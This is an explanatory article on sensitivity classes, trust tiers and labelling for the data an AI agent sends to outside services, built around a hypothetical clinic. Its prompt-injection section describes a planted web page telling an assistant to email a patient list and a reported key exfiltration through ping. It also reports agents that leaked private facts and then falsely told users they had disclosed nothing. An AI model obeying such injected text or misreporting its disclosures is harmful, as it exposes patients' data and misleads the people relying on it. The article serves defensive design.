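# Data sensitivity classes and trust tiers for the external services that AI systems use

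## What an AI system discloses when it calls an external service

Data sensitivity classes and trust tiers are used together to decide which outside companies may receive which data from an AI system. An organisation sorts its data by the harm that disclosure would cause, grades outside services on evidence of how they handle data, and lets each piece of data go only to services with a high enough grade. Governments and hospitals have used such rules for decades, but the rules now have to cover agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can request tool calls and read their results. A tool is a function the agent can ask to have run, such as one that searches the web, queries a database or sends an email. Many tools pass data to an external service, meaning any party outside the deploying organisation that receives data during a task. These parties include the company hosting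 the model, which is easy to overlook.

Staff at a hypothetical clinic use an assistant that reads patient records from the clinic's own database, searches the web, calls a commercial translation service and sends email. An outside company hosts the model. A doctor asks the assistant to check whether a patient's new epilepsy drug is safe to take with her current antidepressant, and to email the patient an explanation in Portuguese.

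### The agent loop and its two exits

Between the doctor and the model sits the client, the software that runs the loop, holds the conversation and carries out or refuses tool calls. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, sets out the loop in five steps:

1. The client sends the model the user's message and a list of the available tools.
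2. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments.
3. The client runs the tool.
4. The client sends a new request containing the original messages, the model's reply and the tool's output.
5. The cycle repeats from the second step until the model replies without requesting a tool.

In the clinic, the model first requests the patient's record, and the client retrieves it from a database on the clinic's own premises. The record first leaves the premises in step four, when the client sends it to the company that hosts the model. This happens even when every tool is local, because the model can only use what the client sends it.

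The model's host receives the same data many times. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent appends each tool's output to the conversation and resends the whole conversation with the next request. A single turn can involve hundreds of tool calls. The agent resends everything instead of pointing to a copy on the server partly, Bolin explains, because some customers have zero data retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI does not store their data. The host still receives the data under this arrangement. A clinic that ran a model on its own machines would avoid sending data to a host, but it would still disclose data to any external services the system called.

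The second way data leaves is through the tool call itself. When the model requests a web search for interactions between the two drugs, the client sends the search terms to a search company. The translation company gets the full text of the letter, and the email provider gets the letter and the patient's address. Each operator receives only the arguments of its own call, and sees other parts of the conversation only if the model has copied them into those arguments.

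A client that runs the tools can inspect the arguments before they are sent. It cannot do this for some tools, such as the web search, web page retrieval and code execution that Anthropic runs on its own servers. There, the model may search several times before any response reaches the client, so the client usually learns of the searches only after they have happened. The clinic therefore mainly has to decide whether to enable such a tool at all.

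Many clients get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting clients to servers that offer tools. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, and SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* calls it the de facto standard for linking agents to business tools. An MCP server gives the client a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for its arguments. The client shows the list to the model, forwards the model's requests to the server and returns the results. A scan in May 2026 found over 21,000 MCP-related endpoints on the internet, according to *Exposed by Design* (2026), whose own survey in July confirmed about 640 active servers.

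Under the design principles of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This keeps a translation server from fetching the patient's record itself, but a model can still paste the record into the text it sends for translation. A server running on the clinic's own computer can still forward its arguments to a company elsewhere. Bolin notes that the sandbox in OpenAI's coding agent covers only the agent's own command-line tool, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

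### What tool arguments give away

Web searches can reveal private information, even though search terms look harmless next to a medical record. Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) measured how much they reveal in *MosaicLeaks*. They wrote 1,001 chains of questions, most of which an agent could answer only by going back and forth between a company's private documents and the public web. A second model then saw only the agent's web searches, in order, and tried to reconstruct facts from the private documents. In one case, the agent searched twice for the 2020 traffic growth of a retailer, Lee's Market, and then included the figure 15% in a search on another subject. No single query disclosed the growth rate, but an observer who saw all three could infer it.

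With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, the observer recovered at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of tasks. Training the model only to answer better raised this to 51.8%, partly because the model searched more. A warning in the prompt reduced it only to 25.5%, whereas training that penalised leaks reduced it to 6.5%. The results are for one simple agent design, and Gurung and colleagues present the setting as a stress test because the observer sees every query from a task. However, a search company that serves the whole task also sees every query.

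Email carries the same risk more directly. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) describes a proof of concept in which Google's Gemini wrote emails that included remembered facts about the user that had not come up in the conversations behind those emails. It disclosed 71% of the personal attributes in its memory to an outside recipient at least once, including a miscarriage, heavy drinking and immigration status. Neither this experiment nor the previous one involved an attacker.

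A clinic would be unwise to rely on an AI assistant's account of what it sent to an external service. *AgentTell* (2026) examines web-browsing agents that reveal private facts through the choices they make on a site. In 34.5% of the 4,663 sessions in which an agent leaked such facts, it explicitly told the user that it had disclosed no personal details.

### Two meanings of trusting a service

The clinic might trust its translation company to keep the letter private, or to give the right dose in the Portuguese text. In computer security, the first is a matter of confidentiality, which means that data reaches only those permitted to read it. The second is a matter of integrity, which means that nobody has shaped the data without being entitled to influence the outcome. Both concerns apply to each service the clinic uses.

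| External service | What it receives | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Model host | The whole conversation, including the record, with every request | The next reply or tool request |
| Search company | The search terms | Pages that anyone may have written |
| Translation company | The full letter | The Portuguese text |
| Email provider | The letter and the patient's address | A delivery notice |

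A service can protect the data it receives but return unreliable results, or the reverse. A public drug database may be the most reliable source the assistant has, yet have no agreement with the clinic about patient data. A search company might sign and honour a strict confidentiality contract and still return a page that an attacker wrote, because the integrity of a search result depends mainly on who wrote the page. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification covers both risks. It requires applications to obtain the user's explicit consent before exposing user data to servers, and to treat tools with caution because a tool amounts to arbitrary code.

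Promises of confidentiality can fail without the customer noticing. From July to November 2026, a team at the security firm Dragos sent AI providers nearly two million prompts containing fake passwords, keys and links, and watched for anyone who tried to use them. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that data from at least three providers was exposed, and that thieves tested some of the stolen keys within hours. Resellers on a marketplace for model access could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging. Some prompts sent to providers in the United States went on to Chinese AI organisations, and the zero-data-retention setting was not reliable. A privacy setting or a published policy is therefore rather weak evidence for grading a service.

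### Prompt injection and the combination of tools

Failures of integrity can lead to failures of confidentiality through prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in data an agent reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the developer Simon Willison (2025) recalls coining the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database executes text that a user typed into a form. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a model's user tries to make it produce forbidden output. In prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attack works because the client joins the doctor's request, the record and the web page into one sequence of tokens, the units of text a model processes, and the model cannot reliably tell which parts carry authority.

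Models have become much better at resisting injected instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of injections hidden in third-party content, up from 96.23%. That still leaves about one failure in 480 attempts, and an attacker can plant as many pages as they like. The tests also came from GPT-Red, the automated attacker whose approach OpenAI used in training the model, so an attacker with other methods might do better. Human attackers had more success against earlier models. In a contest described in Dziemian (2026), 464 people made over 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models, and every model failed at least some of the time.

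Researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities conclude in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security outside it. They conjecture that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside the model. Nobody has proved this, and the OpenAI figures show that training can make attacks much harder. But even if the conjecture is false, a clinic has reason to enforce security outside the model if it doubts that the defences inside will work every time.

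The harm an injected instruction can do depends on the agent's tools. Willison's "lethal trifecta" consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a planted instruction, fetch private data and send it to the attacker. The clinic's assistant has all three. Suppose an attacker publishes a page about epilepsy drugs that includes an instruction for any AI assistant to email the day's patient list to a certain address for a "safety audit". The assistant retrieves the page with its search tool, reads the list with its database tool and sends it with its email tool, and each tool works as its maker intended.

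An AI system can disclose data even without an email tool, because search queries and requests to load images also go to outside parties. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an attack in which text hidden in a code file led Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to read secret keys and send them out through ping, a command for checking whether another computer responds. The agent needed human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but its designers had allowed ping without approval. The keys were sent as part of the address lookup that ping performs.

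Inspecting tools one at a time therefore misses the risk. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) give the example of a mailbox search tool, whose safety depends on what other tools the agent has. They treat risk as a property of the whole session. MCP makes the problem more common because users can easily combine servers from different makers, none of whom chose the combination. Sometimes a single server creates the same risk. Willison cites GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone may file, open private code repositories and publish their contents in a pull request.

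Reco's *The State of Agent Security 2026* (2026) reports that 62% of 500 published MCP servers could both read local data and reach the internet. Reco sells software for controlling such tools. According to SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight*, 82% of the servers could read and write local files and 73% could make outbound connections. About 60% would have both abilities by chance alone, so Reco's figure looks plausible. In an academic census of 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers, *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025), Zhao, Hou and colleagues judged that 27.2% of the servers offered tools an attacker could use in a chain of ingestion, collection and disclosure. Reco counted what a package is able to do, while Zhao and colleagues looked for tools that fit a particular attack, and neither figure measures how often anyone has carried out such an attack.

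### The parts of a scheme

If the model cannot be relied on to decide where data goes, the decision has to be made by a policy engine, which is code outside the model that allows, blocks or refers each tool call. Sensitivity classes give the policy engine categories of data to base its decisions on, defined by the harm or legal breach that disclosure would cause. The clinic might put its opening hours, staff rota and patient records in three separate classes. A label is a machine-readable mark that records which class a piece of data belongs to, who may read it or how far to trust it. The policy engine uses the label, so it has to stay attached when the model turns a record into a letter.

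The clinic assigns external services to trust tiers based on stated evidence about how they handle data. A matching rule sets a ceiling for each tier, which is the most sensitive class of data that its services may receive. The search company's ceiling might be public information, and the translation company's might include patient letters if its contract allows. For the model's host, the check has to happen before the client adds a record to the conversation, because the next request will send that record outside the clinic.

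Without exceptions, such a rule would eventually stop the clinic from doing its job. The patient is entitled to her letter even if her email provider has no grade. A scheme therefore also needs a release procedure, in which a named person can approve an exception to send data to a recipient its label would forbid, and is accountable for that decision.

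## Sorting data into sensitivity classes

A policy engine can treat two pieces of data differently only if they are in different classes. If the clinic puts patient letters and its unpublished accounts in one class, a translation company that is allowed to receive the letters is also allowed to receive the accounts. Organisations usually define classes by how much harm disclosure would do, by which law or industry rule covers the data, or by who may read it. Each method leaves out information that another captures, and some schemes combine them.

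### A ladder of harm

US federal agencies grade nearly all their information by harm, apart from national-security secrets, which have their own system. The scale comes from NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), or FIPS 199 for short. NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards for the agencies. An agency estimates the damage from a loss of confidentiality, of integrity and of availability, which means that people can reach the data when they need it. A limited adverse effect on the organisation or on individuals counts as low impact, a serious effect as moderate, and a severe or catastrophic effect as high. The security category (SC) of a type of information consists of all three ratings:

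SC(information type) = {(confidentiality, impact), (integrity, impact), (availability, impact)}

For public information, the confidentiality rating can also be "not applicable".

Suppose a clinic rates the medication record of a patient with epilepsy. She could lose a job if the record leaked. NIST's examples rate significant harm to a person as moderate if it doesn't involve death or life-threatening injury, so confidentiality is moderate. A wrong dose in the record could kill her, so integrity is high. If the record were unavailable for a morning, the doctor could phone the pharmacy, so a moderate rating for availability seems reasonable.

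SC(medication record) = {(confidentiality, MODERATE), (integrity, HIGH), (availability, MODERATE)}

A computer system usually holds many types of information. For each of the three objectives, the system gets the highest rating of anything stored on it, a rule that NIST calls the high-water mark. Adding a staff rota rated low on all three objectives to the clinic's database would therefore leave the database with the medication record's ratings. FIPS 200, *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (NIST, 2006), then gives the system as a whole the highest of its three ratings. A single "high" makes the clinic's database a high-impact system, which a federal agency would have to protect with the strictest of three sets of security controls.

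To set ceilings for external services, the clinic should use the confidentiality rating alone, not this overall level. A public table of maximum drug doses has no confidentiality rating, but an error in it could kill someone, so its overall level is high. Using the overall level as the class would stop the assistant from sending public information to a search company. NIST merges the ratings because a breach of one objective usually ends up affecting the others. That is a good reason to protect the computer that holds the table, but not to restrict who may receive the table.

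Ratings do not transfer well between organisations. NIST tells agencies to apply the definitions in their own context, and a loss of $50,000 might be minor for a hospital chain but major for a small clinic. The levels are also coarse. NIST's examples of high impact on individuals involve death or life-threatening injury, so a leaked HIV diagnosis could get the same rating as a leaked salary.

A more basic problem is that a ladder ranks every pair of classes, and some pairs can't be ranked. Suppose the clinic decides that patient letters may not leave the EU, and that card numbers may go only to companies that have passed an assessment under the card industry's rules. Its translation company, which is in Portugal and has not passed the assessment, may receive the letters but not the card numbers. The reverse is true of its payment processor, which is in the United States and has passed.

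If card numbers are ranked as more sensitive than letters, a processor cleared for card numbers is automatically cleared for letters, which then leave the EU. If letters are ranked higher, the translation company is cleared for card numbers. Putting both on one level allows both mistakes. Adding levels does not help, because the two kinds of data need different recipients, and neither recipient is simply more trustworthy than the other.

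### Legal and industry categories

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Article 9 gives extra protection to special categories of this data: racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data that identifies someone, health, sex life and sexual orientation. Organisations may not use such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or the provision of medical care.

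Categories can mark data as personal but not secret, which a ranking by harm cannot. A doctor's name and work email address on the clinic's website need no more secrecy than its opening hours. They are still personal data, so a company that collects them needs a lawful reason and the doctor has rights over their use. However, Article 9 has no degrees of sensitivity within a category, so hay fever and HIV are classed alike as health data. The article's list also leaves out things the clinic would badly want to protect, including its bank password.

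The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) sorts payment card data into two classes by its role in a payment. Cardholder data consists of the card number and any name, expiry date or service code that accompanies it. Sensitive authentication data helps the bank confirm that a payment is genuine, and includes the PIN, the printed verification code and the full contents of the magnetic stripe.

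Merchants may store card numbers if they make them unreadable. Names and expiry dates can stay readable, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Does cardholder name, expiration date, etc. need to be rendered unreadable* (2025), though merchants must still protect them by other means when they hold them with the card number. Merchants may not keep authentication data after the bank has authorised the payment, even if they encrypt it. According to the Council's *For PCI DSS, can sensitive account data be stored before authorization?*, the standard sets no time limit on storage before authorisation, and the card brands decide whether merchants may store the data at all. The rules for storing a verification code can therefore change within seconds.

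An agent that takes payments could easily break this rule. Because the client resends the whole conversation with every request, a verification code that a patient types into the chat remains in the history after the payment goes through. Anyone who logs the conversation then stores the code. The clinic would do better to collect the code through a separate payment form that keeps it out of the model's input.

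Health-record standards combine categories with a ranked scale of confidentiality. HL7 develops FHIR, a widely used format for exchanging health records. HL7's *FHIR Data Segmentation for Privacy* describes a label with four parts: a classification, a category, handling instructions and a statement about trust. Every label must have exactly one classification, taken from the confidentiality scale. The category can mark a specific sensitivity, such as substance use or HIV. Two records can therefore both be classified "restricted", while a clinic uses their categories to send only one of them to an addiction service.

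*Proposal 005* (Mandel, 2026) is an experimental design that shows how such tags could control what a hospital sends to a patient's app. The patient's instructions can name categories to withhold and categories she has agreed to release. The hospital withholds a record if it matches both lists, or if the hospital is unsure whether it belongs to a withheld category. If the hospital cannot enforce an instruction, it has to reject the whole request. A further setting covers sensitive data on neither list, which the hospital can withhold, treat as cleared for release or handle under its own policy. Any scheme based on categories needs a default like this because no list will cover everything.

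Mandel lets local rules, not the tags, determine which documents belong in a category. These rules might sort documents by diagnosis or by department. Under a departmental rule, an appointment reminder from a psychiatric unit is classed as psychiatry even if it mentions no illness, while a family doctor's note about depression might not be.

HL7 warns that a label is usually sensitive itself, because it can reveal the nature of the data it protects. If the clinic's policy engine returned the message "blocked: HIV record", the client would add it to the conversation and send it to the model's host. Mandel's design avoids error messages that reveal whether withheld data exists, and a policy engine for an agent should avoid them too.

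### Sets of permitted readers

The third method defines a class by who may read the data. A working paper of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate EU laws, carries a marking that reserves it for "a specific community of recipients". The marking doesn't specify a degree of harm or a legal category. Security teams use a similar system, the Traffic Light Protocol, to share warnings about attacks. The red label limits a warning to the people taking part in the exchange, green lets them share it within their wider community, and clear sets no limit.

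The clinic could give each piece of data a reader set, which lists who may read it. The patient, her doctor and the Portuguese translation company could read her letter, and only the payment processor could read her card number. A ladder of sensitivity levels can't express this, because the translation company and the payment processor may each read something the other may not. Reader sets are also easy to combine, since a text made from two documents may go only to readers permitted for both.

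Lists of readers take a lot of work to maintain, however. A clinic with 200 kinds of document and 30 external services would have to make 6,000 decisions. With classes and trust tiers, it classifies each kind of document once and grades each service once, which takes 230 decisions and a short table to match classes to tiers. A list of readers also omits the reason for each entry. If another company buys the translation company and moves its servers to the United States, the list won't show that the clinic chose the translation company because it was in the EU.

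The table applies all three methods to five items. The harm ratings cover confidentiality only and are one plausible judgement for a small clinic.

| Item | Harm | Category | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | Not applicable | None | Everyone |
| Doctor's published work email | Not applicable | Personal data | Everyone |
| Patient's letter | Moderate | Health data | Patient, doctor, translation company |
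| Card verification code | Low | Authentication data | Payment processor |
| Unpublished accounts | Moderate | None | Managers, accountant |

The doctor's email address and the opening hours differ only in category. The verification code has a lower harm rating than the letter because one stolen code would probably cause a small loss. However, the clinic has to discard the code after payment, while it may keep the letter for years. The accounts and the letter have the same harm rating but no outside reader in common. A short ladder of classes with a few category tags would cover most of these differences, and the clinic could add a reader list for the few documents that need one.

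### Combination and inference

All three methods assume that someone can classify an item by looking at it alone, but the harm often depends on what else the recipient has. In the experiment by Gurung and colleagues, an observer worked out a retailer's growth rate from three web searches, none of which disclosed it by itself. The high-water mark gives a combination the rating of its most sensitive part, so three searches rated low are still rated low together, whatever they reveal.

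In one FIPS 199 example, managers set a system's rating above the high-water mark. A power plant's control system holds sensor data that needs no confidentiality and administrative data rated low, so the high-water mark for confidentiality is low. The managers raise the rating to moderate because a breach could also disclose information about the system itself and how it works. NIST presents the higher rating as more realistic but gives no formula for finding such cases.

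The card industry assumes that thieves will combine data from different sources. A merchant may not keep verification codes even if it holds no card numbers, and the PCI Security Standards Council's *For PCI DSS, why is storage of sensitive authentication data (SAD)* explains why with an example. A thief steals card numbers and email addresses from one shop, and verification codes and email addresses from another. The thief then matches the two sets by email address to get both the numbers and the codes, a danger neither shop could have seen by examining only its own data.

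The leading case on inference in EU law is C-184/20, which the Court of Justice decided in 2022. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online. Declarations could include the name of a spouse or partner, which is not sensitive in itself but can let readers infer the declarant's sexual orientation. The court held that publishing data that can indirectly disclose someone's sexual orientation counts as processing special-category data.

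The court rejected a narrower reading of Article 9, although the wording offered some support for it. The article refers to data "revealing" political opinions or religious beliefs but to data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, and "concerning" could imply a more direct link. The court relied partly on the GDPR's definition of health data as data that "reveal" a person's state of health. It also reasoned that excluding indirect disclosure would undermine the purpose of the extra protection. The court separately found that publishing several items together can make the intrusion more serious, because together they give a detailed picture of someone's private life.

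A Norwegian appeal court reached a similar result in 2025, confirming that the mere fact of using Grindr, a gay dating app, is special-category data. European Law Blog's *Outed, profiled, and unable to prove it* describes that case and a hypothetical one in which an advertising company has a device's location history but not its owner's name. Repeated visits to a gay bar and a sexual-health clinic could still expose the owner if another company can link the device to an account or a payment.

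The class of a web search also depends on who appears to be asking and on what the search company has already received. If the assistant looks up an epilepsy drug and an antidepressant through the clinic's general account, the company cannot tell which patient takes them. If the patient runs the same search from her own account, it reveals something about her health. Even searches from the clinic's account could expose her if later ones in the same task added her village and her unusual job.

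This reasoning, applied without limit, makes almost all data sensitive. A surname can suggest ethnic origin, and a grocery order can suggest religion. The judgment in C-184/20 sets no threshold for how strong an inference must be. A cautious clinic could give everything derived from a patient's record the same class as the record, and lower that class only after a check. This would block many harmless searches, but a clerk who judged each search by its wording would miss harm that comes from a combination of details.

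### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The European Commission considered a much narrower definition of sensitive data in the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. An early draft would have reserved the extra protection of Article 9 for data that directly reveals a sensitive trait, according to Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package*. Visits to a health clinic would no longer have counted as sensitive data, according to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*. Staff could have classified more data by reading it, but the law would have stopped protecting people against the inference of sensitive traits while AI was making such inference easier.

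The Commission dropped this change before publishing the proposal on 19 November 2025 (Brandstätter, 2025, *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*). Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the national data protection authorities, said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

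The published proposal would still change the definition of personal data. Information would be personal for an organisation only if that organisation could identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, whether or not another organisation could. National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026) traces this idea to a recent Court of Justice ruling on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected that the Commission's wording went further than the ruling.

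EU governments agreed their own position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) says they would keep the definition of personal data and add an Article 25a on when pseudonymised data counts as personal. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the privacy group noyb disagrees, arguing that the change would still narrow the definition, so user IDs and IP addresses would regularly fall outside the GDPR. Both accounts could be right, since a new article can limit how a definition applies without changing its words.

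Neither definition has changed so far. Negotiations on the package can begin only after the European Parliament adopts its position, which it had not done when Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) appeared on 24 November. The Commission also proposed an exception that would let special-category data remain in AI datasets and models if removing it took disproportionate effort. The Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the governments want more safeguards on the use of sensitive data to develop and operate AI. These exceptions would change what companies may do with sensitive data without changing its definition.

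Replacing names with codes would probably not solve the clinic's problem, even if Article 25a becomes law. As Lewis Silkin explains the principle, coded data can stop being personal for an independent recipient that has no realistic way to identify anyone, but it remains personal for the clinic and its processors, the companies that handle data on its behalf. The translation company and the model's host would probably both be processors. A letter with the name removed can also still identify a patient if, for instance, it mentions a rare disease and the school where she teaches.

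### How many classes people can apply

FIPS 199 allows 36 different categories for a type of information, because confidentiality has four possible values and integrity and availability have three each. A receptionist could hardly choose among 36 options for every document. A separate NIST guide maps types of information to categories, so specialists can rate "medication record" once and staff only have to recognise one. In 2014, the British government cut its own scheme for official documents from six levels to three. It judged that a simpler scheme would work better, but the change itself doesn't measure how consistently people apply six levels or three.

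Every additional class also creates another boundary that people can disagree about. The clinic can test whether a boundary is useful by asking if it ever changes where data may go. If staff rotas and meeting notes may go to the same services under the same rules, separate classes give staff more work without improving any decision. Tags such as "health data" or "EU only" take less work if software adds them based on each document's source database, so that people only have to choose among a few levels of harm.

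The clinic can also measure consistency directly by having two employees classify the same documents independently. Simple agreement can be misleading when most documents belong to one class. Suppose each employee marks 80 of 100 documents as ordinary and 20 as sensitive, and they agree on 86. If they had assigned the same numbers of labels at random, they would have agreed on about 68, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A standard statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

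κ = (0.86 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.56

A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. In this example, both employees marked the same 13 documents as sensitive, and each marked another seven as sensitive that the other marked as ordinary. So for 14 of the 27 documents that at least one employee marked as sensitive, the class depended on who classified them.

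## How a piece of data gets its label

The clinic's two employees often disagreed about which documents were sensitive, even though they could read each one carefully. An agent may fetch dozens of documents in a few minutes, so someone has to label the data beforehand or software has to label it as the agent fetches it. The label can come from the system that held the data, a person, a program that searches for patterns, or a classifier trained on examples. A remote tool can also send a label with its results, but the client has to decide whether to trust it.

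### The system the data came from

The method that takes the least work labels data by where it is stored, without examining the content. The clinic assigns a class to each location, such as a database, folder or mailbox. For example, it decides once that everything in its patient database is health data, and the client attaches that label to each record the agent retrieves. The clinic has to make one decision per source and update the list when someone adds a system.

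Labelling data by where it is stored goes wrong when data is in the wrong place. If a receptionist pastes a patient's complaint into the notes column of the staff rota, the complaint gets the rota's less sensitive label. A blank form in the patient database gets the same label as an HIV diagnosis. The clinic can predict where under-labelling will happen, because it only happens where staff can type or upload whatever they like.

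Microsoft labels files that its assistant writes according to where their data came from. Since July 2026, a file generated by Microsoft 365 Copilot has taken the highest label found in its source data, as Kusenberg (2026) explains in *Copilot Created the Document*. In his test, Copilot turned a conversation about a fictional acquisition into a Word report and labelled it Highly Confidential, though he hadn't chosen a label. The rule would apply even to a one-line summary that revealed nothing sensitive.

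### A person who marks the document

A person follows the organisation's guidance to pick a document's label from a menu. People can use knowledge that isn't in the text, such as knowing that a routine-looking meeting is about dismissing someone. But labelling by hand takes time. At two minutes each, 100,000 documents would take one person about two years. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (2026), a study of freedom-of-information requests, describes officials' manual review before publication as slow and prone to error.

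People tend to agree on a piece of data's type but not on its sensitivity. Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found this when they built *REDACT*, a set of synthetic records in 25 languages for testing detectors of personal data. Two annotators checked 510 items and almost always accepted the recorded type, such as "passport number". Agreement on the sensitivity tier was 90.5%, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.25. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 87% agreement.

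People also leave files unlabelled. Microsoft plans to release a control for unlabelled sensitive files in January 2027, according to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026).

### Pattern detectors

A pattern detector takes text and returns a list of matches, each with a type and a position. For a payment card, the pattern might be sixteen digits in groups of four. The detector can then look for nearby words such as "card" and apply a checksum, an arithmetic test that genuine card numbers pass. One in ten random numbers also passes the usual card checksum. If the detector ignored nearby words, a clinic with 10,000 sixteen-digit order numbers could expect it to mistake about 1,000 of them for card numbers.

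Pattern detectors need little computing power and no training data, but someone has to write and maintain a pattern for every format in every country. The detectors are fast enough to check data just before it leaves. Microsoft is previewing a Copilot feature that blocks web searches when a user's prompt contains, for example, a passport number, but still lets Copilot answer from internal data. The feature checks only typed text, so it misses a passport number in an uploaded file.

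Pattern matching also misses data that has no recognisable format, such as a sentence about a patient's religion, and many passwords fall into this group. According to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*, scanners for leaked passwords usually look for a known prefix or a long random string, so they often miss a password that looks like an ordinary word in a command.

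### Machine-learned classifiers

A classifier reads text and returns a score for each class. The software applies a label when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the sensitive data but also causes more false alarms. Some classifiers mark the exact sensitive words, while others label a whole document. A general-purpose language model can do either job if the prompt describes the classes.

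Building and running a detector mainly takes computing power and labelled examples. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, describe a small detector they built at Cisco from 1.12 million examples in 77 public datasets. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini relabel all the examples under one set of written definitions. Training took 25 minutes on four graphics processors, and the detector typically checks a text in 20 milliseconds. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a larger model, took 174 milliseconds on the same hardware.

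If the clinic used a hosted language model as the classifier, it would have to send a document to an outside company to find out whether it may do so. A model on the clinic's own machines avoids this problem. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) describes one that runs on a computer with 32 GB of memory and chose the right category for 95.0% of its test documents. An attacker could use prompt injection to make a language model label a sensitive document as public.

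### Measured accuracy

Researchers usually report a detector's recall, the share of sensitive items it finds, and its precision, the share of the items it flags that are actually sensitive.

Most of the comparisons include Presidio, a free detector originally developed by Microsoft, which combines patterns with a small language-processing model for names and places. *Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) tests Presidio and Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, on tidy synthetic examples and on messy ones with typos, abbreviations, missing punctuation or mixed languages. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) covers messages full of harmless numbers, and *PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) merges ten public datasets. *GLiNER2-PII* (Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney, 2026) tests OpenAI's Privacy Filter on legal and medical text. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based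 Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) trains classifiers to label whole documents, using US diplomatic cables that officials had classified and WikiLeaks later published. The best classifier is based on BERT, an older and much smaller language model.

| Detector | Test text | Precision | Recall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 100 tidy examples | 75.5% | 89.3% | Zafar and Nowaczyk |
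| Presidio | 560 messy examples | 74.4% | 78.0% | Zafar and Nowaczyk |
| Presidio | Maths tutoring messages | 25.4% | 74.7% | *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* |
| Presidio | Ten merged datasets | 15.2% | 12.7% | Jha |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100 tidy examples | 92.5% | 91.7% | Zafar and Nowaczyk |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 560 messy examples | 92.0% | 78.7% | Zafar and Nowaczyk |
| Privacy Filter | Legal and medical text | 25.0–27.1% | 64.0–67.1% | Zaratiana and colleagues |
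| BERT | 16,000 diplomatic cables | 92.2% | 86.7% | Zainab and colleagues |

Presidio's recall ranges from 13% to 89%, so one published figure is a poor guide to how well it would do on a clinic's letters. Some of the spread comes from scoring, because Zafar and Nowaczyk accepted any overlap with the right words, whereas Jha required an exact match. Performance also depends on the text. In the tutoring messages, Presidio mistook mathematics for personal identifiers.

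Presidio and Qwen make different mistakes. On messy text, Presidio still found every US Social Security number, but its recall for places fell from 72.5% to 45.7%. Qwen often labelled card numbers as Social Security numbers, and its recall for cards fell from 100% to 54.3%. It also produced unreadable output for 14 of the 560 messy examples.

Language models do much better than Presidio when sensitivity depends on meaning. The most sensitive tier in REDACT includes health, religion and criminal offences, as well as dates of birth. Presidio found 7% of the items in that tier, GPT-4.1 found 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. A language model also wrote the test records, which may have made the items easier for other language models to find, but the developers of both models have since released stronger ones.

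Recall also depends on who decided what counts as sensitive. Hsu and Berlin's detector found 92.3% of the Social Security numbers in one public test set when they scored its output against their own labels, but only 23.7% when they scored the same output against the original labels. In the original labels, strings were often marked as identifiers when nothing in the text showed what they were. For example, "YV9022888" was labeled a passport number in a sentence reminding someone to bring their "YV9022888". A clinic comparing two products should therefore compare their definitions of sensitive data before comparing their recall.

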